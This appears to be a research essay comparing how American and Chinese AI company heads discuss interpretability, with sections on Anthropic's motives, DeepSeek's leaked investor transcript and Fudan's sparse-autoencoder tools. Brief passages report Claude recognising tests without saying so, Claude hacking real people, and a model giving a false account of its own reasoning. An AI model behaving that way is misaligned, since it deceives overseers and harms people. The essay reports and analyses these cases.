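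A simple formula shows how much this could matter. Let q be the share of real problems that resemble the planted ones, which the test catches 90% of the time, and let r be the rate at which it catches the others. The overall detection rate is

0.9q + r(1 − q).

If q is 90% and r is 50%, the rate is 86%, and the planted problems were a good guide. If q is 50% and r is 10%, the rate is 50%, and the test in the table would find 10 of the 20 problems instead of 18. Both pairs of numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. More exercises with planted problems would not reveal them, because such exercises measure only the 0.9, the detection rate for planted problems.

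The false-alarm rate has the same weakness. To know that an alarm is false, an auditor has to know that the model is sound, and no one can certify that any large commercial model is free of hidden problems. When a reading suggests deception and no other method confirms it, the reading may be wrong or the other methods may have missed the deception.

Problems that arise by accident and that people later discover by other means could provide better evidence than planted flaws. If a company recorded its readings of a model's internals before each release, investigators could check after every incident whether those readings had shown a warning. This would still leave out problems that never come to light, but Anthropic's incident investigations are already producing cases to test.

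## Why American executives raise interpretability

Amodei has said far more about interpretability than any other American company head, so a good explanation has to account for both his essays and the others' relative quiet. He may believe in the work because of how Anthropic began. He may also want to recruit researchers, win customers, influence policy or improve the company's reputation.

These motives can all be present at once, and nobody can observe them directly. A fact helps to choose between two explanations, A and B, only if one of them made it more likely:

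odds after = odds before × (chance of the fact if A) / (chance of the fact if B).

American executives may raise interpretability out of conviction or for commercial reasons. Anthropic's founders began studying the insides of language models in 2021, two years before the company released a product, which is more likely if they were motivated by conviction than by commerce. Amodei's 2025 essay does little to settle the question, because someone with either motive would have written it.

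### Olah and the founding of Anthropic

Amodei describes Olah as one of the first people to study systematically how AI models work internally, at Google and then at OpenAI. When they and their colleagues left to found Anthropic, they made this research central to the company and applied it to language models. Superposition then blocked progress for a while, but they kept going, even though a company interested only in sales or publicity would have had good reason to stop.

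Olah, a co-founder, also shares control of Anthropic. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, a company owned by the seven co-founders receives 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. Interpretability therefore has a founder's support at the top of Anthropic, but not at Meta or Microsoft.

Anthropic's research and public statements fit this history. Interpretability is one of seven areas on the company's *Research* page and accounts for 35 of the 232 posts listed, or about 15%. In July 2023, well before his essay, Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that Anthropic had done foundational work in interpretability, which he defined as the science of trying to understand why AI systems behave as they do.

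The founders' belief in interpretability was also useful for raising money from the start. Anthropic announced a $580 million funding round in April 2022 under a headline about building "steerable, interpretable, robust AI systems". Their early support for interpretability therefore isn't evidence of conviction without a financial motive, even though Anthropic had no customers yet.

If executives raise interpretability out of conviction, they should also emphasize it fairly steadily, but Amodei gave it much less room in his 2026 essays. He may have changed his mind about how much it can achieve, as some of the field's researchers have. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because conviction could then explain both why he talked about interpretability and why he later talked about it less.

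### Recruitment

Amodei also uses his 2025 essay to recruit. He says it is an ideal time to join the field and mentions that Anthropic's interpretability team is hiring research scientists and engineers. If Goodfire is right that the world has fewer than 150 full-time interpretability researchers, hiring even ten good ones would make a difference.

Recruitment was probably not Amodei's main purpose, though. He urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to invest more in interpretability, which would increase competition for the researchers he wants to hire and raise their pay.

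Companies can also recruit interpretability researchers without their chief executives' help. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have needed these researchers too, but Hassabis and Altman have said little in public to attract them. Nanda has done much of that work for Google DeepMind through his posts and talks. Recruitment explains only a few sentences of the essay well.

### What customers pay for

Amodei has publicly said that Anthropic would seek a commercial advantage from interpretability. It is unclear whether customers want interpretability enough to explain his interest in it.

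American lenders that refuse someone credit must give the specific reasons, which they can often do by using a simpler model. A diagram of a model's internal circuits would be a slow substitute, since each one took Anthropic's researchers hours in 2025 and a large bank decides on thousands of applications. Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in interpretability, writes that tracing a model's answer in medical diagnosis or finance "may be key" to using AI in those fields in the future.

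Goodfire is the clearest case of a business built on interpretability. It sells tools for inspecting and changing models. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, has used Goodfire's classifiers, which read a model's internal activity, to find personal information in customers' messages. Goodfire has also worked on Evo 2, a model trained on DNA by the Arc Institute, a research organisation in California. Goodfire found that it could recover a species' place on the tree of life from the model's internal activity. Science may be a better market than lending, because biologists want the knowledge inside the model, while loan applicants only want a reason for one decision.

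Anthropic took part in Goodfire's $50 million funding round in April 2025, a week before Amodei's essay appeared. According to *Reflections on Dario Amodei's Urgency of Interpretability*, this was Anthropic's first investment in another company. Amodei mentions investing in interpretability start-ups without naming any, and thanks Tom McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist, for comments on his draft. Olah commented on a draft of Goodfire's essay. Both companies stood to gain from more enthusiasm for the field. But the investment was small for Anthropic, and could just as easily have been meant to support research as to make a profit.

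Anthropic does not appear to use interpretability as a selling point for any product. The cover of its Form S-1 gives the company's purpose as developing AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity" and does not mention interpretability, though a cover is too short for this to prove much. Mowshowitz's close reading of the filing, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), is better evidence. None of his ten main points concerns interpretability, and he identifies the core of the business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI improve its successors. He would probably have noticed if Anthropic had presented interpretability to investors as an important source of revenue.

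Anthropic has presented interpretability to investors as one use for their money. In March 2025 it said a new funding round would help deepen its research in mechanistic interpretability and alignment. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (2026) reports that the company again listed safety and interpretability research among the uses of its 2026 round, along with computing power and products. By then Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $47 billion, nearly all of it from people and companies paying to use Claude.

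Businesses seem to pay for reliable, controllable models rather than for interpretability itself. Kahn reports that many of the steps Anthropic took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control, which helped it win large corporate customers. A bank can value a reliable model without caring how anyone checked it. Anthropic's researchers have also released work that a company guarding a "unique advantage" would keep to itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the code for training natural language autoencoders, as well as trained autoencoders for popular open models, and competitors can use both.

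### Interpretability in American policy documents

Amodei's 2025 essay recommends disclosure rules and opposes a legal duty to scan models, so interpretability could serve as an argument for lighter regulation. A company can tell legislators that interpretability is promising but too immature to require by law, and ask them to fund research in the meantime.

The US government soon adopted part of that position. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, has a short section on interpretability, control and robustness. It says that engineers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, and that this makes advanced AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The section recommends a research programme led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and priority for the subject in the national plan for AI research.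 The Action Plan does not propose requiring companies to examine their models.

The Action Plan's passage on interpretability may not have come from Amodei's essay, published three months earlier. DARPA had already run a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021, and the plan's military reasons differ from Amodei's. Amodei certainly had policymakers in mind, since he thanks Ben Buchanan, formerly the Biden White House's adviser on AI, for comments. But Anthropic's formal advice on the plan, sent in March 2025, had six headings: security testing, export controls, security at the laboratories, energy, government use of AI, and economic effects. Anthropic would have given interpretability a heading if the company were using it mainly as a lobbying argument. Anthropic did welcome the passage once it was in the plan.

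Interpretability has mattered less in legislation. California's SB 53, passed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, much as Amodei had suggested when arguing for interpretability. The law lists what a framework must cover, including risk thresholds, outside assessments and the security of the model's parameters, but the list does not include interpretability.

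Anthropic's later conduct also fits poorly with a simple wish for light rules. By June 2026 Amodei wanted binding tests by outside parties, and he made that case without mentioning interpretability. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Calvin had attacked Anthropic over a leaked draft bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Anthropic clearly does try to shape regulation in ways that suit it, but the dispute over the bill concerned state powers and how easily a government could block a model. Neither issue depends on whether anyone can read the model's features.

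Policy may still explain why all three requests in the 2025 essay relate to interpretability, but not why Anthropic had been funding the research since 2021.

### Admitting ignorance and offering a remedy

Reputation is the hardest motive to rule out. An executive who admits that nobody understands these systems seems candid, and if he then describes his own company's research on the problem, the admission also promotes the company. Presenting interpretability as the remedy helps Anthropic in particular, because it is stronger in that field than most of its competitors.

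Kahn makes a similar argument about *The Adolescence of Technology*, which he calls a "novella-length marketing message" as well as an impassioned call to action. He stresses that he is not accusing Amodei of insincerity, but argues that what Amodei thinks humanity needs happens to match how Anthropic already presents itself to customers. His evidence is how often the essay mentions Claude's constitution, which competitors lack. Kahn does not discuss interpretability, so his reading applies to it only by analogy, though the analogy is good. But a company seeking a good reputation could use a constitution just as well, so reputation explains why Anthropic offers a remedy, but not why it offers interpretability, which was available to it because of its history.

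Other journalists are less generous. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Examines Anthropic's IPO Filing and Its AI Narrative* (2026) summarises an article that calls the company's messaging a master class in "narrative capture". One example is a Vatican address in which Olah told Pope Leo XIV that Anthropic keeps finding mysterious things inside its models, including states that function like joy, fear and grief. According to the article, many researchers would scoff at the suggestion that models have inner experience. Such talk can make a product seem impressive even when it sounds like a warning, because it suggests that the machine puzzles its own makers. But Olah's job is to report what he finds, and withholding unsettling results would be worse.

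The filing shows that Anthropic takes reputation seriously as a business matter, since it lists Amodei's own reputation among the risks to investors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Its risk factors run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves if shareholders later sue, so that length isn't proof of candour. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger because it mentioned existential risk only briefly and treated alignment as a fairly ordinary problem.

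Amodei's strategy makes it difficult to separate reputation from conviction. In what he calls the "race to the top," Anthropic shows that responsible development is possible, and competitors then have to match it. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei says these pressures work far better when the company applying them is at the frontier. The strategy needs safety work to bring customers and praise, because otherwise nobody would copy it. Evidence that interpretability is good publicity therefore can't show that Amodei is insincere.

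Sacrifice would be better evidence of sincerity. In the same reply, Amodei lists things Anthropic did in the previous year that helped safety and cost it money, such as using strong filters against biological weapons, delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He includes the company's extensive safety reports, which contain some interpretability findings, but doesn't list interpretability research separately. That seems right, because the research costs something but hasn't visibly forced Anthropic to give up a large market. McQue (2026), in *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, reports that critics expect outside shareholders will now test the company's willingness to put safety ahead of profit.

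### The charge of false reassurance

Some critics worry more about interpretability's effects than about executives' motives. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie warned that interpretability research could give people a false sense of control and help companies appear safer than they are. Explaining a few circuits well may suggest that somebody understands the whole model. Comparing interpretability to an MRI adds to the risk, because patients trust MRI scanners, which doctors have tested for decades.

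The American investors who told the British parliament that the black-box problem was solved were giving this kind of reassurance. Their case suggests that people who want fewer rules offer it more readily than those doing the research.

Amodei's 2025 essay is not very reassuring, since it argues from how little anyone understands about models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made Anthropic's own tests look less trustworthy by reporting that Claude Opus 4.6 could be aware it was being tested without saying so. A company that used interpretability only to reassure people would have had little reason to publish that finding.

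The danger is greater when Anthropic explains its own failures. Lindsey says his team's work is in demand partly for forensic investigation and "legible public communication about the causes of misalignment." The public does need such explanations, but Anthropic has an interest in what they conclude. Mowshowitz lists, among Calvin's complaints, a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that incidents of Claude hacking real people were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. Whatever evidence the letter rested on, a false account of a model's motives would be harder to challenge if it came with a diagram of the model's features, because outsiders can't rerun the analysis without access to Claude's parameters.

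In the foreword to Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report*, company president Daniela Amodei writes of Anthropic's progress that she "wouldn't expect anyone to take that on faith". Embedded evaluators who could repeat the company's measurements would be a good answer to critics. Until evaluators have repeated them, Anthropic's readings of Claude's internals are the company's own evidence about itself.

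### What the differences among companies can show

If American nationality explained the talk, the heads of all these companies would share it. They don't.

| Company | Interpretability research | Main source of revenue | Statements by its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Central since its founding in 2021 | Business use of Claude | Four prepared, two volunteered |
| Google DeepMind | Well-known team, now focused on practical problems | Google's advertising and cloud services | Hassabis: one answered, one volunteered |
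| OpenAI | Published features from GPT-4 in 2024 | Subscriptions and business use | Altman: one answered |
| Microsoft | Not a public priority of its head | Software and cloud services for businesses | Nadella: none since a 2016 essay on explainability |
| Meta | Not a public priority of its head | Advertising | Zuckerberg: none found |
| xAI | Not a public priority of its head | Mostly subscriptions and advertising | Musk: one volunteered |

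The commercial explanation fits Microsoft poorly. The company sells to banks, hospitals and governments, the customers most likely to need reasons for a decision, yet Nadella has not made interpretability a theme. Musk's praise for a competitor's work is also hard to explain commercially. Google DeepMind shows that a strong research team is not enough to make a chief executive talk about interpretability. Smith, a member of that team, and his colleagues announced their own move to practical problems, and Hassabis did not campaign for either the old programme or the new one.

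Between April 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew enormously and it prepared to sell shares to the public. This should have given Amodei more commercial and reputational reasons to promote interpretability, but he gave it less space in his essays. Over the same period, his policy aims shifted from disclosure to binding tests, and researchers' expectations of what the methods could do also changed. Because the later essays had other subjects, this is only modest evidence that policy and his view of the science affect how much he says about interpretability, and that sales do not drive it.

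Recruitment and commerce therefore look like secondary motives, and nationality on its own explains almost nothing. The remaining explanations are harder to separate. Anthropic is the only company in the table that combines a founder of the field among its owners, an unusually active policy programme and a reputation built on safety. Because only one company is far ahead of the rest, any trait unique to it will fit the pattern, whether or not it is the cause.

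A rival founded by interpretability researchers but without a safety brand would help show whether Anthropic raises interpretability because of its history or for the sake of its reputation. It would also help if Anthropic's researchers found something inside a profitable model that no outsider could have detected, and the company published the finding and withdrew the model.

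## What Chinese company heads say in public and to investors

In a small sample of interviews, speeches and investor talks by three Chinese company heads, none raised interpretability unprompted. Yang Zhilin of Moonshot AI discussed it when an interviewer asked, and he thought a model that had stopped making things up would not need to explain itself. This fits the claim that Chinese heads hardly mention the subject, but the sample is small and its longest text is a leaked transcript that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

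### The sample and the search words

The sample consists of Liang Wenfeng's closed meeting with DeepSeek's investors in May 2026, extracts from his two earlier interviews, a two-hour interview with Yang from around the start of 2024, the AGI-Next summit in Beijing in January 2026, and published notes on an address by Tencent's leaders in November 2026.

The search covered five Chinese words: *kejieshi* (可解释, "interpretable" or "explainable"), *heixiang* and *heihe* (黑箱 and 黑盒, both "black box"), *jili* (机理, "mechanism") and *anquan* (安全, "safety" or "security"). The sample includes Yang's interview and the summit in English translation, so the search used the English equivalents for those two.

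Some of the hits were unrelated to interpretability. Yang compared AI to a black box with a power cord and a data cord to make the point that data was running short. At the summit, Yao Shunyu of Tencent said Chinese researchers prefer "safer problems", meaning research that somebody has already shown to work.

The sample includes no full speech or interview by Zhang Peng of Zhipu, Yan Junjie of MiniMax, Robin Li of Baidu, Eddie Wu of Alibaba, Liang Rubo of ByteDance, Zhou Hongyi of 360 or Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI, so it can't show whether they have discussed interpretability. Zhou runs a security company and Lee writes books about AI for general readers, so both probably have more occasion than Liang Wenfeng to talk about how well people understand these systems.

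### How Liang's transcript became public

Liang seldom speaks in public. According to *这份42页的PDF，确实很“梁文锋”* (姚, 2026), the fullest public record of his thinking used to be two interviews with Anyong, a publication of the business news company 36Kr, in May 2023 and July 2024. In the passages 姚 quotes, Liang explains how his firm went from owning one graphics card to ten thousand, says curiosity was the main reason, and argues that Chinese companies should contribute original technology. He doesn't discuss the inside of models in these passages, but a few quotations are not enough to justify a grade of "absent".

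A 42-page PDF that purported to be the transcript of a 20 May investor meeting began to circulate in July 2026. According to a note in the file, speech-recognition software transcribed 3 hours and 44 minutes of audio, an AI system tidied the result, and nobody marked who was speaking. 姚 found no public copy of the recording. Huxiu's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026) reproduces the text with a warning that neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed it.

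The best evidence that the transcript is real comes from the newspaper *National Business Daily*. In *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*, 李 and 温 (2026) write that an unnamed institution that had invested in DeepSeek, and so was in a position to know, confirmed the May meeting and vouched for the content. Bloomberg had reported in May, two months before the leak, that Liang reaffirmed his commitment to open source and to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any mental work a person can) at one or more investor meetings.

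Other versions of his remarks agree with the PDF on most points. *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026), from the Chinese media outlet elsewhere, collects 52 remarks from several sources. Tencent Tech, a news service of the company that makes WeChat, published 118 passages sorted by topic, which Wu translated into English in *Revisiting Liang Wenfeng’s Four-Hour Transcript From a 2030 Vantage Point*. The Tencent Tech version's opening passages follow the PDF closely on the company's vision and technical plans. In one place, Liang appears to praise "not open-sourcing" as a form of restraint, where the PDF has "open source". Wu suspects a transcription error, and the PDF's wording makes much more sense.

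The agreement among these versions is weaker confirmation than it looks, because they may all come from one recording or even one transcript. Tencent also invested in DeepSeek, so its news service is not disinterested. Still, a forger would have had to invent hours of consistent talk about chip supplies and staff options that an investor was willing to vouch for. The transcript is probably genuine in substance but unreliable in its exact wording.

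The errors make a search for a single technical term less reliable. The software seems to have turned the names of two Anthropic models, Opus and Mythos, into "Office" and "MIS". It could have garbled a passing mention of *kejieshixing* in the same way, but it could hardly have hidden a discussion of the subject, because the surrounding sentences would still be about what happens inside a model.

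### Four hours on chips, open source and AGI

李 and 温 count about 34,000 characters in the full text. Liang spoke for roughly two and a half hours, then took questions for about an hour. None of the five search words appears in the text, including *anquan*, the ordinary Chinese word for safety.

Most of the meeting concerned how DeepSeek plans to reach AGI with fewer chips than its American competitors. Liang said the company had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. He defended releasing its models openly and said it priced access so that the hardware paid for itself in ten months. He repeatedly presented restraint as a strategy, arguing that a company that tries to take all the profit from AI will lose to one willing to take less.

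He said DeepSeek's research follows what he called the main line, which has run from language models through chain of thought to agents (systems that carry out tasks using software). He considered images and sound a component of intelligence, worth adding but not central. He ruled out 3D and video generation, and saw no need at this stage for "world models", which simulate an environment. Interpretability was not among the priorities or the exclusions he listed.

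The most natural point for Liang to raise interpretability was when he described what would come after agents. He expects continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as a new employee does. Such a model could then help design its successor, and eventually design it alone. Asked whether there would be a critical point, he said there would not, but that progress would be non-linear because AI speeds up AI research. He looked forward to this mainly because it would save work. Once models could improve themselves, he said, they could take over the tedious job of developing robots.

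Amodei cited the same development in September as a reason to slow down. A model that designs another model might pass on a flaw that no person chose, and a model that keeps learning after release may no longer match the one its developers tested. Neither Liang nor his investors mentioned these problems, though the investors asked roughly twenty questions, including one about whether human taste would still matter once AI could improve itself.

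In a note beside the passage on continual learning, Wu warns of trouble if employees "can't find out why it changed". The note comes close to a call for explainability, and an English reader of Wu's version could easily mistake it for Liang's and credit him with more concern than he expressed.

### Hallucination as a product problem

One investor asked about hallucination, the tendency of language models to state false things confidently. Liang answered that better post-training could reduce it. Post-training is the stage after a model has learned from a huge body of text, when engineers shape how it responds. He said companies had not put much effort into hallucination, and that DeepSeek saw it as a product problem it would deal with but not a priority. The same answer appears in slightly different words in elsewhere's collection, so the PDF is not the only source for it.

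Liang proposed a black-box approach, changing the model's output by training it differently, without first finding out what inside the model produces the false statement. Anthropic's circuit tracing had already suggested a mechanism for one kind of hallucination. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, declining to answer seems to be the default, and features for familiar names switch that default off. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, it may answer anyway with made-up details.

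Liang's approach may still be the better one for a company with few chips and many users. Engineers can measure how often a model invents facts and reduce that rate through training without knowing which circuit is responsible, as OpenAI did when it fixed its overly flattering chatbot. Nobody at the meeting asked Liang about deception. His approach is less suited to that problem, because a model trained to sound honest may become harder to catch.

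DoNews' *梁文锋的8个“不”和1个“要”* (2026) notes that Liang Wenfeng avoided technical terms even for methods closely associated with DeepSeek, such as multi-head latent attention, which reduces the memory a model needs. This makes his silence about interpretability less surprising, and is a reason not to read too much into it. He did talk at length about chip compilers and model sizes, so he was willing to be technical when the subject affected cost or supply.

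Liang also told the investors that he likes to let employees spend about half their time on research they choose. Someone at DeepSeek could therefore be working on interpretability without Liang thinking it worth mentioning to shareholders.

A rough calculation shows how little the silence proves. Suppose a reader begins by thinking it equally likely that Liang cares about interpretability and that he does not. Suppose also that, if he did care, he would have a 30% chance of raising it in a talk of this length, and that otherwise he would never raise it. After the meeting, the probability that he cares is

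0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41%.

The 30% is a guess, and a high one for an audience of investors. If it were 10%, the probability would fall only from 50% to 47%. The meeting is much better evidence of Liang's message to investors, which was that DeepSeek would spend its money and attention on AGI.

### Yang Zhilin's answer on explainability

The clearest counterexample comes from an interview with Yang in the Chinese technology publication Overseas Unicorn around the start of 2024, more than a year before Amodei's essay. The interviewer said that the explainability of models was controversial and that Anthropic kept emphasising it, then asked Yang what he thought. The interviewer added that Yang had just described AI as a black box, and that people have not worked out how their own brains function either.

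Yang replied that explainability is fundamentally a question of trust. He said that if a model never hallucinated, or very rarely did, its output would not need explaining because it would be correct. He added that explanation might be only one part of alignment, and that a chain of thought could count as a form of explanation. He expected scaling to solve hallucination, and by scaling he meant more computing power and the right data, including in post-training.

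The exchange is graded "answered". Yang spoke mostly about explainability in the broad sense, but the question was about Anthropic's work and the black box, so the surrounding sentences do concern the inside of models. Altman's reply in Geneva a few months later received the same grade. Both men thought people could trust a model without understanding its internal workings, Altman because existing systems seemed safe and robust, and Yang because sufficient accuracy would justify that trust.

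This view makes sense for the product Yang was selling. Moonshot's Kimi assistant was known for reading very long documents, and someone who asks it for a figure in a contract wants the right figure and perhaps the page number, not a diagram of the model's internal circuits.

But the argument covers only questions whose answers people can check. Nobody can check a model's goals this way, so a low error rate on factual questions is little evidence of whether the model would behave differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. A model can also give a correct answer with a false explanation of how it got there, as Claude did when it added numbers. Yang's treatment of chain of thought as explanation has the same problem. OpenAI's chief scientist made a more careful version of Yang's argument in July 2025.

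Yang's reply can fairly be compared with Hassabis's, because Hassabis answered a similar question from Dwarkesh Patel at about the same time. Hassabis wanted much more research, while Yang saw little need for it. This difference fits the supposed national contrast, but Altman's reply was closer to Yang's than to Hassabis's.

### Tang Jie and machines that explain themselves

On 10 January 2026, Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted AGI-Next, a summit with leaders of several of China's best-known AI developers. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* is an English translation of the proceedings, cut by about half from a 40-page Chinese transcript.

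Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, came closest to discussing interpretability. He proposed "letting machines explain their own behavior" as something they should learn next. He said a system that generates large amounts of content could explain why it had produced it, what the system itself was, and what its goals were. He presented this as a step towards self-awareness and, perhaps one day, consciousness.

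Tang raised the idea without being asked, and a reliable account of a model's goals would be useful to an alignment auditor. But he described an ability the model would have, whereas interpretability gives people a way to check what the model says about itself. His remark is therefore "not counted", like Nadella's call for intelligible machines. Testing the model's account against its internal activity would be interpretability, but Tang does not propose this in the translation.

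Tang is also not Zhipu's chief executive. Zhang Peng holds that post, so even if Tang's remark counted, it would be evidence about the company's leadership rather than its head.

Yang also gave a talk at the summit, mostly about getting more out of each unit of training data and handling longer texts, according to ChinaTalk's short summary. Near the end he quoted a conversation with Kimi about why people should keep developing AGI. The answer was that giving it up would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, and that fear must not halt progress. This acknowledges fear of AI, but the summary does not mention any method for finding out whether that fear is justified.

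The panel's moderator, Li Guangmi, set four topics: how AI companies are diverging, the next technical paradigm, agents, and the chance that a Chinese team will lead the world within three to five years. None was about safety or how models work inside. Li called Anthropic "a great source of inspiration for China" for its focus on business customers, coding and agents. DeepSeek's investors asked Liang about Anthropic's spending on post-training and its products for finance and law. So people in the Chinese industry follow Anthropic closely, and in the 2026 conversations they were interested in how it makes money.

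### Tencent's promise of human control

Tencent's leaders, including Pony Ma and the company's president, Martin Lau, discussed AI safety in a podcast recorded for staff for the company's 28th anniversary in November 2026. Tencent then released written notes. According to 凤凰网科技's *腾讯28周年司庆讲话全文* (2026), the leaders acknowledged that everyone now wonders whether AI will be safe. They answered that AI must benefit humanity, remain under human control and strengthen human creativity. They also argued that the world needs many different AI systems for AI to be safe.

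In the passage, Tencent's leaders did not explain how people would keep control or know if they had lost it. They did not offer interpretability, which is one possible answer, or any other technical method. Zuckerberg's 2025 letter was just as general about safety.

The notes do not record who said what, so nobody can attribute the safety passage to Ma personally. The rest is mostly an appeal to staff to rebuild every part of the business around AI before competitors do. In that context, a single paragraph on safety shows that the leaders expected employees to care about the subject, and perhaps expected outsiders to read the passage.

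### The Chinese statements compared

| Speaker | Occasion | Date | Audience | Interpretability | Nearest subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng | Two interviews with Anyong | May 2023 and July 2024 | Business readers | None in the extracts | Curiosity and original research |
| Yang Zhilin | Interview with Overseas Unicorn | Around the start of 2024 | Technology readers | Answered | Explanation as a matter of trust |
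| Yang Zhilin | AGI-Next talk | January 2026 | Researchers and industry | None in the English summary | Fear must not halt progress |
| Tang Jie | AGI-Next talk | January 2026 | Researchers and industry | Not counted | Models that explain their own behaviour |
| Liang Wenfeng | Closed investor meeting | May 2026 | Investors | Absent | Hallucination and self-improving AI |
| Pony Ma, Martin Lau and colleagues | Tencent anniversary podcast | November 2026 | Staff, then the public | None in the passage on safety | Human control of AI |
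| Zhang Peng, Yan Junjie, Robin Li, Eddie Wu, Liang Rubo, Zhou Hongyi, Kai-Fu Lee | – | – | – | Unchecked | – |

Only Liang's investor meeting can be graded fully "absent". The other texts don't mention interpretability either, but editors cut or summarised them and may have removed a mention. ChinaTalk's editors, for example, left out half of the summit and reduced Yang's technical talk to a few paragraphs.

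The small number of people is a bigger problem. Apart from Amodei, this comparison has texts from seven heads of American companies or their AI divisions, and three of them (Hassabis, Musk and Suleyman) have raised the inside of models at least once without being asked. If Liang, Yang and Ma each had the same three-in-seven chance of doing so, the chance that none of them would is

(4/7)³ ≈ 19%.

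That probability is too high to rule out coincidence. The real figure is probably higher still, because the American search covered more occasions per person, so each executive had more chances to bring the subject up. The Chinese heads in the sample clearly differ from Amodei, who has written about interpretability in four essays, but so does every other American executive.

### Investors in the United States

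Liang's meeting was private, and the host asked the investors not to repeat what they heard. The fair American counterpart would be a recording of Amodei or Altman speaking privately to shareholders. Without one, this comparison relies on Anthropic's written material for investors, which lawyers and communications staff helped to word.

That material shows that interpretability also gets less attention when the audience is American investors. A reader who knew Anthropic only from the cover of its share filing and Mowshowitz's ten main points about it would think the company says as little about interpretability as DeepSeek does.

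Liang had just raised more than 50 billion yuan, according to Tencent Tech, when he told investors that he would buy as many chips as he could get at a reasonable price. Ideally, he said, he would spend all the money within six months. Anthropic, by contrast, has twice named interpretability research among the uses of the money when announcing funding rounds.

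## Interpretability research in China

Chinese company heads rarely mention interpretability, but Chinese researchers have published mechanistic interpretability work since at least February 2024, more than a year before Amodei's essay. A group at Fudan University in Shanghai has built some of the field's open tools, and Alibaba has at least two teams training sparse autoencoders on its Qwen models.

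### Llama Scope

In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained 256 sparse autoencoders on Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. Most of the team is at Fudan University, and some members also work at Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed institute. They trained one small and one large dictionary of features at each of four places in all 32 layers of the model. At one of the four places they used a transcoder, a variant that predicts a processing step's output from its input.

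The small dictionaries have about 32,000 features each and the large ones about 128,000, for a total of roughly 21 million. Many of these features represent the same concept at different layers. Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features for a single middle layer, so Fudan covered a whole model but in less detail than Anthropic covered that one layer.

The Fudan researchers measured quality in several ways. The simplest is the share of the model's activity x that the rebuilt copy x̂ captures:

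explained variance = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²,

where ‖x‖² is the sum of the squares of the numbers in x. If x is (3, 4) and the copy is (3, 3), the error is 1 out of 25, and the copy explains 96%.

A copy can score well on this measure and still lose information the model uses, so the researchers also replaced the original activity with the copy in the running model and measured how much worse the model predicted the next word. For one large dictionary in a middle layer, the prediction loss rose by 0.162. On the usual logarithmic scale, this means the model typically gave the correct next word about 15% less probability than before.

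To test whether people can understand the features, which neither number measures, the team sampled 768 features from three layers, including some from an older type of autoencoder. It gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the 20 passages that activated each feature most strongly. GPT-4o described the pattern and scored it from 1 (no discernible pattern) to 5 (a clear pattern with no exceptions). The team checked some of the features by hand and found that about 10% made no sense.

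He and colleagues acknowledge that this test covers only the strongest activations. A feature that GPT-4o labels "war" might also respond weakly to unrelated text, and the label would then mislead an auditor who trusted it. An auditor using a small dictionary could also miss a specific concept because the dictionary has no feature for it. One large dictionary had a feature for Brexit alone, while the closest match in the small ones was a general feature for historical movements.

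### Attention, and the Dallas sentence again

OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), the Fudan group's software page, lists seven papers from February 2024 to September 2025. The software can run on Huawei's Ascend chips. In 2024 the Shanghai group was also one of two that proposed transcoders, and the American company Anthropic relies on a version of them for its circuit tracing.

The group's most original work concerns attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one word to another. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads, which copy information forward from earlier in the text. Some heads have an obvious function, such as predicting "Potter" after "Harry" when the full name appeared earlier, but most do not. As with single neurons, this is probably because each head performs several functions and may share them with other heads.

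*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 32 attention heads in each layer with about 32,000 much simpler ones, trained to reproduce the original layer's output. Only 128 are active at any word, and each head can write only one kind of information.

They then looked at how the model reads the sum "36+62=". Three of the simple heads pick out the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. Claude 3.5 Haiku also adds by combining a rough size with an exact last digit, so two models from different companies seem to have learned related methods.

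A drawback of the method is that the replacement for each attention layer has 512 million parameters, eight times as many as the original. Hendrycks and Hiscott argued that an explanation small enough to understand must leave out most of a model, and the full explanation here is larger than what it explains. It is still useful for answering a single question, because few of its parts are active at once. The simple heads were about as easy to interpret as sparse autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons on a small model, they did better in six, worse in three and about the same in the rest.

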